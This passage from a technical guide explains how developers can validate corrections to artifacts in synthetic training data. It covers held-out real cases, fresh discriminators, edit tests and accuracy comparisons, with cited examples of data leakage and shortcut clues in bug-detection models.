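Developers should divide the real cases before they start. In the running example, they could use 200 of the 400 real summaries to find artifacts, write prompts and calculate weights, and reserve the other 200. When the correction is finished, they run three tests:

1. **A fresh discriminator.** They generate new summaries with the corrected process, or apply the selection or weights to new summaries, and train a discriminator that played no part in the correction, preferably of a different type. It trains on half of the reserved summaries and is tested on the rest, and then the halves swap roles. A second discriminator of the same design does the same with uncorrected summaries, for comparison. Both should receive the answers.
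2. **The edit test.** They train a new task model on the corrected data and again insert mark B and the control sentence into real summaries. Some insertions should use new wordings, because a generator told to avoid "the pharmacist checked the dose" may write "the family confirmed the medication list" instead.
3. **Accuracy on the reserved real cases.** Over several training runs, they compare the new task model with one trained on the same number of uncorrected cases, so that a smaller training set does not distort the result.

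| Fresh discriminator | Effect of mark B | Accuracy on reserved cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Disappears | Rises | Accept the correction |
| No change | Disappears | Rises | Accept it, since the remaining differences did not prevent the gain |
| Score falls | Remains | No change | Keep looking, since the correction removed other differences |
| Score falls | Disappears | Falls | Reject it, since it probably removed useful cases or added a new artifact |

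Accuracy on real cases matters most, but 200 summaries are too few to detect a small gain. If exactly one of the two models is right on 40 of the 200, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3 points, so a gain of less than about 6 points could be due to chance. The edit test is less limited by sample size because it can also use unlabeled summaries.

The reserved cases must not have influenced the synthetic ones. Eslamloo and Roy trained a random forest on generated methods and tested it on the real methods that had served as examples in the prompts. Its AUC was 0.83, but fell to 0.57 when they removed from the training data all generated methods based on the real bugs in the test set. No generated method was an exact copy of a real one, so a search for exact duplicates would not have exposed the problem.

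A model can also score highly on real cases by using a clue that happens to work on them. In another test, Eslamloo and Roy gave models the faulty and repaired versions of each real method and had them pick the faulty one. CodeBERT reached 70% accuracy and CodeT5 75%, but picking the shorter version reached 85%, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 pairs in which the repair added nothing, CodeBERT scored 54% and CodeT5 50%. Developers should therefore also report accuracy on real cases where a known clue is absent or misleading, such as summaries with an error but without mark B.

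The answers in the reserved set also need checking, because errors in them can distort the result, as happened at first in Mahmud's benchmark.

Human reviewers can't replace the fresh discriminator, because they may miss differences that a classifier would find. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience told real bugs from generated ones with 55% accuracy and mistook more than half of the generated bugs for real ones.

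If the correction fails and the developers revise it, they need new real cases to check the revision. With only 200 in reserve, they could use 100 for each of two attempts, but each check would then detect only larger effects.
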